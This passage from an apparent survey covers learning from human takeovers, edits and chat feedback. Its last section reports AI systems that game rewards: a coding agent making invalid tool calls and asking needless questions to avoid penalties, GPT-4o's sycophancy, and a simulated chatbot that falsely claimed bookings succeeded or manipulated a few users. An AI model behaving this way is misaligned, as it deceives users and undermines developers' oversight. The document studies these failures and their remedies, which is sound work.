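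They also used Q-OIL to improve a two-armed robot's vision-language-action model, a large pretrained model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The strongest baseline combined imitation of takeovers with reinforcement learning.

| Task | Test trials per method | Q-OIL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 50% | 0% |
| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 10 | 70% | 30% |

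The bottle result is clear, but the pouring result is less clear because two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 18% of the time. Both methods learned the first half of each task, so the benefit came from the hard part at the end, such as stretching the pocket open.

Two other projects from 2026 also don't treat takeovers as expert demonstrations. *ROVE* (2026) concerns humanoid robots, which are so hard to control remotely that human corrections are often hesitant or wrong. It learns a value function from mixed-quality data and uses that function to extract a better policy. On real manipulation tasks, it outperformed the methods it was compared with and kept improving over several rounds of takeovers.

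*BEE* (2026) instead uses the consistency of corrections in each direction of movement. If people always lower a gripper by about the same amount but move it sideways unpredictably, the learner should follow their corrections closely in height but remain free to explore sideways. *BEE* trains a model to predict the correction and its variability, and constrains the robot more tightly where the variability is low. It reports an average score of 91.2%, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods, and the fewest takeovers on all its real-world tasks.

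### Late, cautious and inconsistent supervisors

People react late, and sometimes they don't react at all. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) lists further difficulties, including that some people give feedback much more often than others and that people may leave before training ends. HG-DAgger is the method least affected by delay, since it doesn't use the steps before a takeover. But it depends on the human to prevent accidents, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

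Pronovost and colleagues measured the effect of delay with simulated supervisors who pressed the stop button a fixed number of steps too late.

| Delay in steps | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 99% |
| 8 | 27% | 100% |
| 20 | 35% | 99% |
| 32 | 1% | 99% |

RIFT still succeeded 95% of the time when the supervisor missed 99% of the steps that called for a stop. A missed stop only makes the average penalty smaller. Needless stops hurt more because they end the run, so the learner never sees what would have come next. RIFT succeeded 92% of the time when 80% of acceptable runs contained a needless stop, but only 61% when 99% did.

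These results came from training for 2.5 million steps. At ten steps per second, the rate in Luo and colleagues' robot tests, a person would have to watch for about 69 hours. With only a few hours of real supervision, late and missing signals would probably matter much more, because there would be fewer runs to average them over.

A cautious supervisor may also stop behaviour that an expert would consider normal. When Pronovost and colleagues made the simulated supervisor object to the descent speeds of an optimal lander, RIFT learned to approach the ground more slowly. It also circled back for a second attempt after a failed landing, which neither the expert nor the earlier policy had done. The new policy met the supervisor's safety standards and still completed the task, though presumably more slowly than necessary.

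Supervisors who take over at different distances also cause a problem. Suppose one takes over 30 metres from the van and another waits until 15 metres. RLIF penalises the car for being 20 metres away whenever the first supervisor is on duty. A learner that minimises takeovers gains nothing by going closer, so it ends up satisfying the more cautious supervisor. Expert Intervention Learning would receive contradictory constraints for the same distance, and HG-DAgger would get more data from the person who takes over more often.

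A lenient supervisor can also let small losses accumulate. Luo and colleagues consider a supervisor who tolerates any action that reduces the expected total reward by less than δ. They show that the learned policy can fall short of the supervisor's standard by up to

$$\frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where ε is the share of steps in which it acts differently from the supervisor. If γ is 0.99 and the policy differs in half of its steps, the total shortfall can be 50 times the threshold. On a keyboard, an error hidden by the silence margin affects one word, but a robot can make a slightly poor choice at every step of a run without anyone reacting.

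### When takeovers become rare

As a policy improves, takeovers provide less data. In the last round of Kelly and colleagues' training, the learner avoided trouble so well that the researchers collected fewer than the planned 2,000 human actions. This is good for the supervisor, but it doesn't show that the policy can handle every hazard. Even if a car completes 300 independent drives without a takeover, the true takeover rate could still be as high as 1% of drives.

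The remaining errors are also hard to learn from. The data include no takeovers for hazards the car hasn't met, and a supervisor with good judgement takes over before the worst situations develop. The data therefore contain many recoveries from slight deviations and few from serious ones, which is another form of the sampling bias in users' corrections.

Kelly and colleagues suggest using takeovers to estimate when a policy is in a situation it can't handle. They train several neural networks on the same data and measure how much their outputs disagree, which tends to be high in unfamiliar situations. They record this disagreement whenever the human takes over, and set a warning threshold at the average of the last quarter of the recorded values.

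In simulation, Kelly and colleagues started the car in difficult positions where the networks' disagreement was above or below this threshold. Positions above it led to 12 times as many collisions per metre and 20 times as many departures from the road as those below it. They propose that a car could hand control to a more conservative system whenever disagreement is above the threshold. However, the networks may agree and still be wrong, in which case a hazard that no supervisor has reacted to would raise no warning.

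## Learning from edits to generated text

When a user edits a machine-written email, the final text depends on the draft as well as on what the user wanted. Agarwal and colleagues could assume that a word typed on the keyboard was what the user had wanted all along, but an edited email may show only the changes that the user thought worth making.

### Three signals in one edited draft

Suppose a writing assistant drafts "I hope you are well. The meeting has moved to Thursday." The user deletes the first sentence and sends the rest. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that this edit supplies three kinds of training data, which researchers usually study separately. The final text is a demonstration of what to write. The two versions form a preference, because the user chose the final text over the draft. The edit distance, which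 is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the final text, is a cost. Here the user deleted five of the draft's eleven words, so the cost is 0.45 per draft word.

In Misra and colleagues' protocol, the learner trains on a log of contexts $x$, drafts $y$ and final texts $y'$. It then writes drafts for T new rounds, aiming to keep the total edit cost low. If the user changes nothing, then $y' = y$, which they call an empty edit. The three signals treat empty edits very differently.

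| Signal | What the edit above teaches | What an empty edit teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Write "The meeting has moved to Thursday" | Write the same draft again |
| Preference | The short version is better than the long one | Nothing |
| Cost | The draft had a cost of 0.45 | The draft had a cost of 0 |

The second row follows from the formula for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the standard method that Misra and colleagues use for preferences. For each pair of texts, DPO minimises

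$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_0(y'\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, β is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the final text more likely relative to the draft. If the two are identical, the terms cancel and the pair has no effect.

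Suppose users leave 600 of 1,000 drafts unedited, and 60 of those contain a mistake that the user missed. Imitating the final texts would teach the model to repeat those mistakes. Learning from the amount of editing would rate the 60 drafts above one from which a user removed a single comma. Preference learning would exclude the 60 drafts, but also the 540 good ones, so it would learn only from corrected drafts, which are a biased sample.

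When a user only partly edits a draft, imitation treats a merely acceptable text as the target. For example, the user might ideally have sent "Meeting moved to Thursday" but not bothered to trim the sentence. A preference for the user's version over the draft is still correct, because the edit improved the draft, and the preference doesn't imply that the user's version is the best possible.

### Earlier work that described preferences in words

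The tasks in this research come from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). They left the language model unchanged and tried to learn a short description of what each user liked. After an edit, their method, CIPHER, prompts a language model to infer a preference, such as "bullet points", that would explain the change. For a new document, it finds the most similar earlier documents, merges the preferences inferred for them and adds the result to the prompt.

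When the user changes nothing, CIPHER keeps the preference description it used for that draft, treating the lack of edits as confirmation that the description was right. If a language model had to explain the empty edit, it would infer that the user had no preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds, with GPT-4 playing a user who wanted different styles for different kinds of document. Compared with no learning, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance from 48,269 to 32,974 on summaries and from 31,103 to 8,391 on emails. Giving the model the true preferences reduced the totals to 6,573 and 1,851, so CIPHER's descriptions of those preferences left a lot of room for improvement, especially on summaries. A simpler method, which learned one description from the early rounds and applied it to every document, did worse than no learning on summaries, with a total of 65,218.

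Gao and colleagues used GPT-4 as a simulated user, and whether it left a draft unedited depended on how they prompted it. When they asked it to edit a draft directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the preference. They had to ask it first whether the draft was acceptable and request an edit only if it wasn't.

They also had three people edit a mixture of 20 summaries to match a stated preference. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preference. But they were told to edit whatever didn't match someone else's preference, so this doesn't show how often people overlook problems in their own emails.

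### How Misra and colleagues model an editor

Misra and colleagues instead train the model itself, and ask how much data each signal requires. They define the best policy, π*, as the one that minimises expected edit cost plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. It has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}$$

where c(x, y) is the expected cost of the user's edits to draft y. If β is 0.1, reducing a text's expected cost by 0.1 makes the text about 2.7 times as likely.

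Their main assumption about users is the balance equation. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that a user turns draft y into y′. Then

$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)}$$

If the best policy writes the short email three times as often as the long one, a user who receives the long email must turn it into the short one three times as often as a user who receives the short one does the reverse. Edits are therefore noisy but lean towards better texts. It follows that the chance of a pair favouring y′ over y is σ((c(x, y) − c(x, y′))/β), which is the form that DPO needs. (The printed version leaves out β.)

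Even a user who only ever improves drafts violates the equation, because that user never changes a better text into a worse one, while the best policy still gives the worse text some probability. In Misra and colleagues' one worked example, the user writes the best text with some probability and otherwise picks a text at random, regardless of the draft. Real editors presumably behave quite differently, so the equation is best seen as a convenient approximation.

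The second assumption is that the user turns any draft into the best text with a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$. This excludes mistakes that no user ever notices. Together with the balance equation, it implies that editing brings the texts closer to the best policy:

$$\text{distance after editing} \;\le\; (1-\gamma_{\min}) \times \text{distance before editing}$$

Distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of texts.

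### Which signal needs the least data

A model that imitates the final texts learns to write like its earlier drafts after users have edited them. If its distance from the best policy was 0.5, training is guaranteed to bring that distance down to at most 0.05 when $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.9, but only to 0.45 when $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.1. Collecting more edits of the same drafts doesn't improve these guarantees. Imitation needs relatively few examples, on the order of log|Π|/ε², to come within ε of its limit, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies.

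A developer can reduce the remaining error by deploying the new model, collecting edits to its drafts and training again. If $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.2, the distance is at most 33% of the original after five rounds of training and 11% after ten, ignoring estimation errors. Misra and colleagues prove that regret from this repeated training grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The method needs no revealing action. This result doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues' limit of $T^{2/3}$, because the only objective here is edit cost, which the learner observes in every round, and the assumptions rule out bad drafts that users never edit.

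Preference learning has no remaining error under these assumptions, so with enough data it can reach the best policy even if users make only partial edits. But it needs more examples by a factor of

$$\frac{C}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(V)^2}$$

C is small if the logged pairs cover the texts that other candidate policies might write. V limits how far those policies can move from the original model. The factor 1/σ′(V)², where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, is about 91 when V is 2 and about 23,000 when V is 5. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the candidate policies stay close to the original model.

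Learning from the amount of editing requires a model that predicts how much a draft will need. To avoid trusting predictions about unfamiliar drafts, Misra and colleagues use the largest amount of editing that any plausible model predicts. Their method needs more data when the candidate models are more complicated and when the original model rarely writes what the best policy would write. For example, if the best policy writes a text half the time and the original model writes it 1% of the time, that text alone adds 0.01 × 50² = 25 to the factor that multiplies the data requirement. The method can still do well if the log covers other policies poorly.

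A developer rarely knows $\gamma_{\min}$ or how well a log covers other policies, so the theorems don't settle which method to use in practice.

### Letting a bandit choose

Misra and colleagues' solution is to train several policies and let new users' edits decide between them. They call this a late ensemble. In each round, it picks the policy with the lowest value of

$$\text{average edit cost so far} \;-\; \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{\text{times used}}}$$

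where t is the number of the round and α controls exploration. Suppose α is 1 and, at round 100, policy A has averaged 0.40 over 80 uses and policy B has averaged 0.50 over 20. The formula gives 0.16 for A and 0.02 for B, so the ensemble tries B again, because B's average is less certain. With only a few policies to compare, 200 rounds can be enough to find a good one, whereas they would be too few to train a model.

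The alternative is an early ensemble, which trains one model on the imitation and preference losses together. The developer has to set the weight of each loss before seeing any new users.

The experiment used the email and summary tasks, with a separate hidden list of preferences for each type of source document. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, wrote the drafts, and a larger one, Qwen3 32B, played the user. The *strong user* edited a draft to satisfy every preference on the list. The *weak user* edited for only some of them, chosen at random. Each kind of user produced a log of 20,000 summaries and one of 10,000 emails. Misra and colleagues ran the test for 200 rounds, always with the strong user, and averaged the results over three seeds.

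The table shows the average edit distance per word of the draft, according to who produced the training log.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Imitation | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| Preference learning | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
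| Late ensemble | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

Imitation reduced the cost of summaries by 43% when it learned from the strong user but by less than 2% when it learned from the weak one. To see why, suppose a user wants four features, the drafts have none, and each edit adds two at random. No final text has all four, so there is no example of the best text to imitate. But every pair of draft and edited text shows that adding features is an improvement, so preference learning can produce better texts than any in the log.

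Preference learning beat imitation on both of the weak user's logs. However, on the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training, which the theory doesn't explain. The training itself may have gone wrong, since models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetition before measuring, but it suggests that the models had other problems too.

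The late ensemble never had the lowest cost. On the strong user's emails, its average cost was higher than that of every policy it chose between, which must be partly luck, since its cost varied by about 0.11 between seeds. Its advantage is avoiding very bad results. In the table, its cost is never more than 0.084 above the best method's, while the early ensemble's is 0.150 above the best on the weak user's emails. Misra and colleagues' own worst-case figures, 0.159 for the late ensemble and 0.161 for the early one, are practically equal. When another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played the user at test time, the figures were 0.086 and 0.096.

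Their version of learning from cost is hard to implement, so they did not test it, and edit costs affected the experiment only through the bandit's choices.

A language model with a fixed list of preferences simulated the user throughout, with nothing to make it skim a draft or send it unread. Replacing it with another simulated user doesn't test what happens when people miss mistakes. With real users, the bandit would favour a policy whose mistakes went unnoticed, because an unedited draft has a cost of zero. Misra and colleagues leave a study with people to future work.

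### Follow-up messages from real users

In a chat, people usually ask for changes instead of making them. Much of the evidence about these requests comes from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in return for free access. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the messages in about a million conversations. Users refined a request or gave feedback on the last answer in 26.5% of messages, about 21 times as often as they expressed praise or satisfaction (1.25%).

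In a follow-up message, the user describes what was wrong but, unlike in an edit, doesn't supply the right answer. Jin and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite its answer using the user's message, and trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. They discarded a rewrite if a separate reward model scored it below the original, and report that this kind of filtering was essential. Training on the preferences also worked better than training the model to imitate the rewrites. On mathematical and other reasoning problems, average accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the follow-ups in that test came from simulated users who pointed out known errors.

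Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had less success with a similar idea in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to requests that had led to complaints, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model Vicuna to imitate these answers. The table shows the results with requests from WildChat.

| Training data | Short test questions (MT-Bench) | Longer real requests (WildBench) |
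|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers, written without seeing the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers, written after seeing the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the complaint helped on short questions but hurt on longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in longer requests, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes follows those requests less closely. Imitation may also contribute to the harm, given Jin and colleagues' comparison.

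Liu and colleagues also found reasons to distrust praise. Some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused, and requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Feedback is hard to detect automatically, too. In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, their classifier found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

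Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoid both classifying the message and writing a new answer. They show the model the user's follow-up and measure how this changes the probability of each word, or part of a word, in its original answer:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Here o is the follow-up, $y_i$ is the i-th piece of the answer and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. Suppose a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. If seeing the complaint lowers the model's probability of continuing after "yes" from 0.6 to 0.1, the score for that continuation is log(1/6), or about −1.8, and training makes the model less likely to continue. If the follow-up is about something else, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

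They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations. Training on conversations selected for containing feedback raised its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 49.3% to 51.9%. Training on a random sample of the same size raised it only to 50.7%, and lowered the score on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts from 14.0 to 13.4. The method therefore tolerates noisy data, but selecting useful conversations still helps.

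By comparison, imitating the logged answers cut a smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate from 37.9% to 18.9%. Many of those answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that their method can't distinguish an honest follow-up from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe answers.

### Who complains

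All these methods depend on users saying something. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and found them in 63%. In 79% of the failed conversations, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One reason is that most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user never replied to the AI's response. Among longer failed conversations, the share with no overt sign was 50%.

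Language models assigned these labels. Two of the models agreed on 94% of the labels for failures, but models can make the same mistakes, so agreement doesn't prove that they were right. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests and found fewer failures, most of them still invisible. This test is weak evidence about today's users, because the people who made the requests never saw the new answers.

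Some users complain much more than others. In a second study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a language model rate how skilfully people used the chatbot in about 27,000 conversations. Among the most fluent users, 64% of conversations contained a failure, and 59% of those failures were visible. Among the least fluent, the figures were 24% and 12%. Fluent users asked for harder things, which helps to explain their higher failure rate.

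In 100 conversations, the most fluent users would produce about 38 visible failures and the least fluent about 3, a ratio of 13 to 1. The ratio for all failures is less than 3 to 1. A model that learns from complaints would therefore give fluent users' preferences more weight than their share of use. Part of this difference comes from how fluency was rated, because pushing back on a poor answer counted as a sign of fluency and passively accepting it counted against. But a developer who has only the complaints faces the same bias whatever its cause.

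*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) tried to remove such a bias in a simulation where users' willingness to give feedback depended on the topic and their mood. The plain average of the feedback missed the system's true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model that estimated quality separately for each topic, then weighted the topics by how common they were, missed it by 4 to 13 points. However, the model relied on prior information about how users decide whether to give feedback, which a log of complaints doesn't contain.

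## When the learner can avoid being corrected

If every correction lowers a system's reward, training reinforces whatever makes users correct the system less often. It can reduce corrections by giving better answers, but also by giving no answer or making errors that users don't notice.

Suppose a coding assistant gets a reward of 1 when the user accepts its work and −1 when the user corrects it. The work is right with probability p, and the user notices an error with probability q. The expected reward is

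$$1 - 2(1-p)q$$

An assistant that is right 40% of the time gets an average reward of −0.2 from a user who notices every error, so doing nothing is better if its reward is 0. Raising accuracy to 80% raises the average to 0.6, but so does staying at 40% and making errors that the user notices only a third of the time. The reward depends only on the error rate multiplied by the chance that the user notices an error, so it can't be used to tell the two changes apart.

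Training makes behaviour more likely if it led to higher rewards, so the assistant can learn to avoid corrections without planning to or understanding what a correction is.

In Agarwal and colleagues' protocol, a learner that maximises reward gains nothing by withholding suggestions, because it receives no more reward for leaving the suggestion bar blank than for making a suggestion that the user corrects. The learner can gain by withholding suggestions if it receives less reward for a rejected suggestion than for no suggestion.

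### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

The company Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts a programmer's next change. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion and keeps typing to reject it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how the company trains Tab's model on these reactions. Wrong suggestions distract programmers, and sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what someone will do next. The company therefore wanted a model that shows nothing when it is unlikely to be right.

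In the post's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only if p is above 25%. To set any other threshold τ, a developer can use rewards of 1 − τ and −τ. The model never has to output a probability, because training on these rewards favours showing a suggestion when p is above τ and withholding it when p is below τ. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

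Cursor reports that its new model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. This is good for users who find wrong suggestions distracting, but it doesn't show whether they wrote code faster.

GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, used a separate filter. According to Jain, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that the filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor guesses that the score estimated the chance of acceptance.

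### Choosing the threshold by time saved

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive a threshold from the programmer's time. Let V be the time needed to check a suggestion, L the time spent waiting for it, E the time needed to edit it after accepting it, and W the time needed to write the code by hand. If rejecting a suggestion doesn't change W, showing one saves time only when

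$$p > \frac{V + L}{W - E}$$

Suppose there is no wait, and a short suggestion takes 3 seconds to check, 3 to edit and 15 to write by hand. The threshold is then 25%. For a longer suggestion that takes 6 seconds to check, 12 to edit and 60 to write, the threshold is 12.5%. A fixed threshold of 25% would therefore hide some long suggestions that are worth showing.

Mozannar and colleagues couldn't estimate these times well from Copilot's logs. Their best model of checking time explained only 13% of the variation. So they predicted only whether programmers would accept each suggestion, and hid the ones they were least likely to accept. Their data covered 535 programmers at Microsoft and about 169,000 suggestions.

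They calculated which suggestions the filter would have hidden from past users, but did not try it on live users. The table gives the results per 1,000 suggestions. The last column applies the rewards from Cursor's example.

| Hidden | Shown | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 225 | 22.5% | −25 |
| 253 | 747 | 212 | 28.3% | 25 |
| 529 | 471 | 179 | 38.0% | 61 |

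(For the last row, Mozannar and colleagues give an acceptance rate of 45.6%, which they expect to be an overestimate. Programmers would have accepted 46 of the hidden suggestions, or 4.6% of all suggestions, but the paper's formula removes only 4.6% of the accepted ones.)

The strictest filter has the highest acceptance rate and the highest reward, but it hides a fifth of the suggestions that programmers would have accepted. It may still be worthwhile, because programmers would have accepted only 8.7% of the hidden suggestions, which is below both thresholds in the example above. But a developer who looked only at the acceptance rate would not see that any useful suggestions had been lost.

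Programmers may also reject a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with the suggestion itself. In an earlier study, 21 programmers labelled what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model correctly predicted whether they would accept a suggestion 84% of the time with these labels, compared with 62% without them. Some rejections are therefore probably due to bad timing. Mozannar and colleagues add that a suggestion can be useful even if the programmer rejects it.

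Users are also more likely to accept short suggestions. If each line of a five-line suggestion independently has a 90% chance of being right, the whole suggestion is right only 59% of the time. Showing just the first line raises the chance of acceptance without improving the model's code.

To test for this bias, Mozannar and colleagues took 164 programming problems with known solutions and used an acceptance model to rank every possible beginning of each solution, including the complete solution. When the model was given the problem description and the first few lines of the solution, the top-ranked beginning was in the shortest fifth for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token (a word or part of a word). This pattern did not appear when the model was given only the description. The model was also trained only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may already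 have been short.

### What a hidden suggestion can teach

When a system withholds a suggestion, the user writes the code unaided, and the system can compare that code with the suggestion it hid. Withholding is the revealing action from Agarwal and colleagues' protocol. If the reward is based only on acceptance, this comparison doesn't affect it, because withholding earns 0 whether the hidden suggestion was right or wrong.

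The basic training rule in Jain's account shows the consequence. Each round contributes

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s,\theta)\cdot R(s,a)$$

to the update, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, a is what the model did in situation s, and R is the reward. If R is 0, the round contributes nothing.

Suppose the model withholds certain suggestions as if users would accept only 15% of them, when users would actually accept 60%. It forgoes an expected reward of 0.35 each time, and it can discover the mistake only by occasionally showing such a suggestion at random. If the developer instead compared the withheld suggestions with what users typed, 20 withheld rounds would contain about 12 matches. The match rate is an imperfect estimate of the acceptance rate because people also accept suggestions that differ from what they would have typed, but measuring it requires no extra blank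 rounds.

These rounds aren't a representative sample either, because the model withholds suggestions when it is unlikely to be right. They mostly show what users wanted in difficult situations.

Waiting can also improve the next suggestion. Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, study a system that can wait for another letter before it completes a word. A suggestion of ℓ letters has the reward

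$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the system shows nothing} \\ (1-\alpha)\ell - \beta & \text{if the user accepts} \\ -\alpha\ell - \beta & \text{if the user ignores it} \end{cases}$$

where α is the effort of reading each letter and β is the effort of looking at the suggestion.

Suppose a user has typed "th" and is equally likely to want "this" or "they". With α = 0.35 and β = 0.115, suggesting one of the two words has an expected reward of 0.18, so a system that considers only the current step would make a suggestion. But the next letter will identify the word, and the system can then suggest the last letter. With later rewards included, suggesting a word immediately is worth 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.53, so a system that counts them would wait.

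This advantage disappears at more realistic values of α. At Chitnis and colleagues' default of about 0.08, suggesting immediately is better. In simulations with an ideal typist, they found no evidence that a system trained to plan ahead made typing faster than a fixed threshold did. For a keyboard, the information from a round in which the system withholds suggestions is probably more useful for training the model than for choosing the next suggestion.

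### Asking questions to avoid risky edits

Cursor also trains a coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. Composer can edit files and run commands, so it has more ways than Tab to avoid a bad reward. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two that appeared during training.

The first involved tool calls, which the agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer could therefore avoid a negative reward by making an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, and training made it do so more often. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

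The second problem was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking when an edit was risky, so the rate of edits fell steeply.

The post doesn't give the reward formula, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an accepted edit earns 1, a rejected edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question is better, whether the request is unclear or just difficult. If the chance is still below 50% after the user answers, asking another question is again better than editing.

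Tracking which edits users rejected would not have revealed the problem, because there was no edit to reject. Cursor found it by monitoring how often Composer edited code. Jackson and colleagues report that they changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, but they don't describe the change in detail.

One possible fix is to give a question the reward of the edit that eventually follows, minus a small penalty. If an edit earns 1 when accepted and −1 otherwise, and the penalty is 0.1, a question that raises the chance of acceptance from 40% to 80% has an expected reward of 0.5. A question that leaves the chance at 40% has an expected reward of −0.3, which is worse than the −0.2 expected from editing immediately.

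### Training on approval

A chatbot can avoid negative reactions by agreeing with its users, which researchers call sycophancy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this develops. A reward model, which predicts how people will rate an answer, learns to score answers higher when they mirror the user's views. A chatbot trained to maximise those scores then agrees more often, whether or not the user is right.

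In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

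The tests before release had looked good. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But that trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was poorly suited to detecting behaviour that people like but that isn't good for them. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and OpenAI has since said that it is adding one. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

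*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied similar training in simulation. In one task, a user asks a chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training on their reactions, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In the formula at the start of this section, q was close to zero when the user gave feedback, because the user couldn't see the error.

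Williams and colleagues then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming success, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

The harm can also fall on only a few people. When just 2% of the simulated users in another task rewarded harmful answers, the chatbot learned to give such answers to those users and behave normally with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not change. A company that looked only at average satisfaction or these tests would have missed the problem.

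Language models played the users in these experiments, and Williams and colleagues designed some of those users to reward bad behaviour. The results therefore show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens with real people.

### Scoring omissions and outcomes

One remedy is to score omissions, as in Cursor's treatment of broken tool calls. This works best when the developer can tell what the system should have done. A keyboard can compare a suggestion it didn't show with the word the user typed, but when a coding agent asks a question instead of making an edit, there is no record of the edit it would have made.

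Developers also have to find each loophole before they can close it. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this easier than a simulated test does, because people who are trying to get something done will object if the system cheats. Each attempt to exploit the reward then alerts developers to a loophole. This is plausible for failures that users notice, such as an agent not editing a file, but less so for errors they overlook. Most of Anthropic's paid testers, for example, approved a clearly dangerous command.

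The other main remedy is to measure outcomes that don't depend on the user's reaction. An airline's records show whether a booking exists, whatever the chatbot told the customer. A developer can run tests on code, although a system may learn to pass them without doing what the user wanted.

Many practical measures are only partly independent of the user. Cursor records whether Composer's edits remain in the code. In a live comparison, an updated version of Composer 1.5 improved this measure by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. An edit that remains is better evidence than immediate approval because the programmer has had more time to find faults. But edits with unnoticed bugs also remain, and an agent that attempts only easy edits may score well. The developer therefore needs to track how many edits the agent makes, and can ask about randomly chosen rounds without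 a correction to estimate how many errors go unnoticed.

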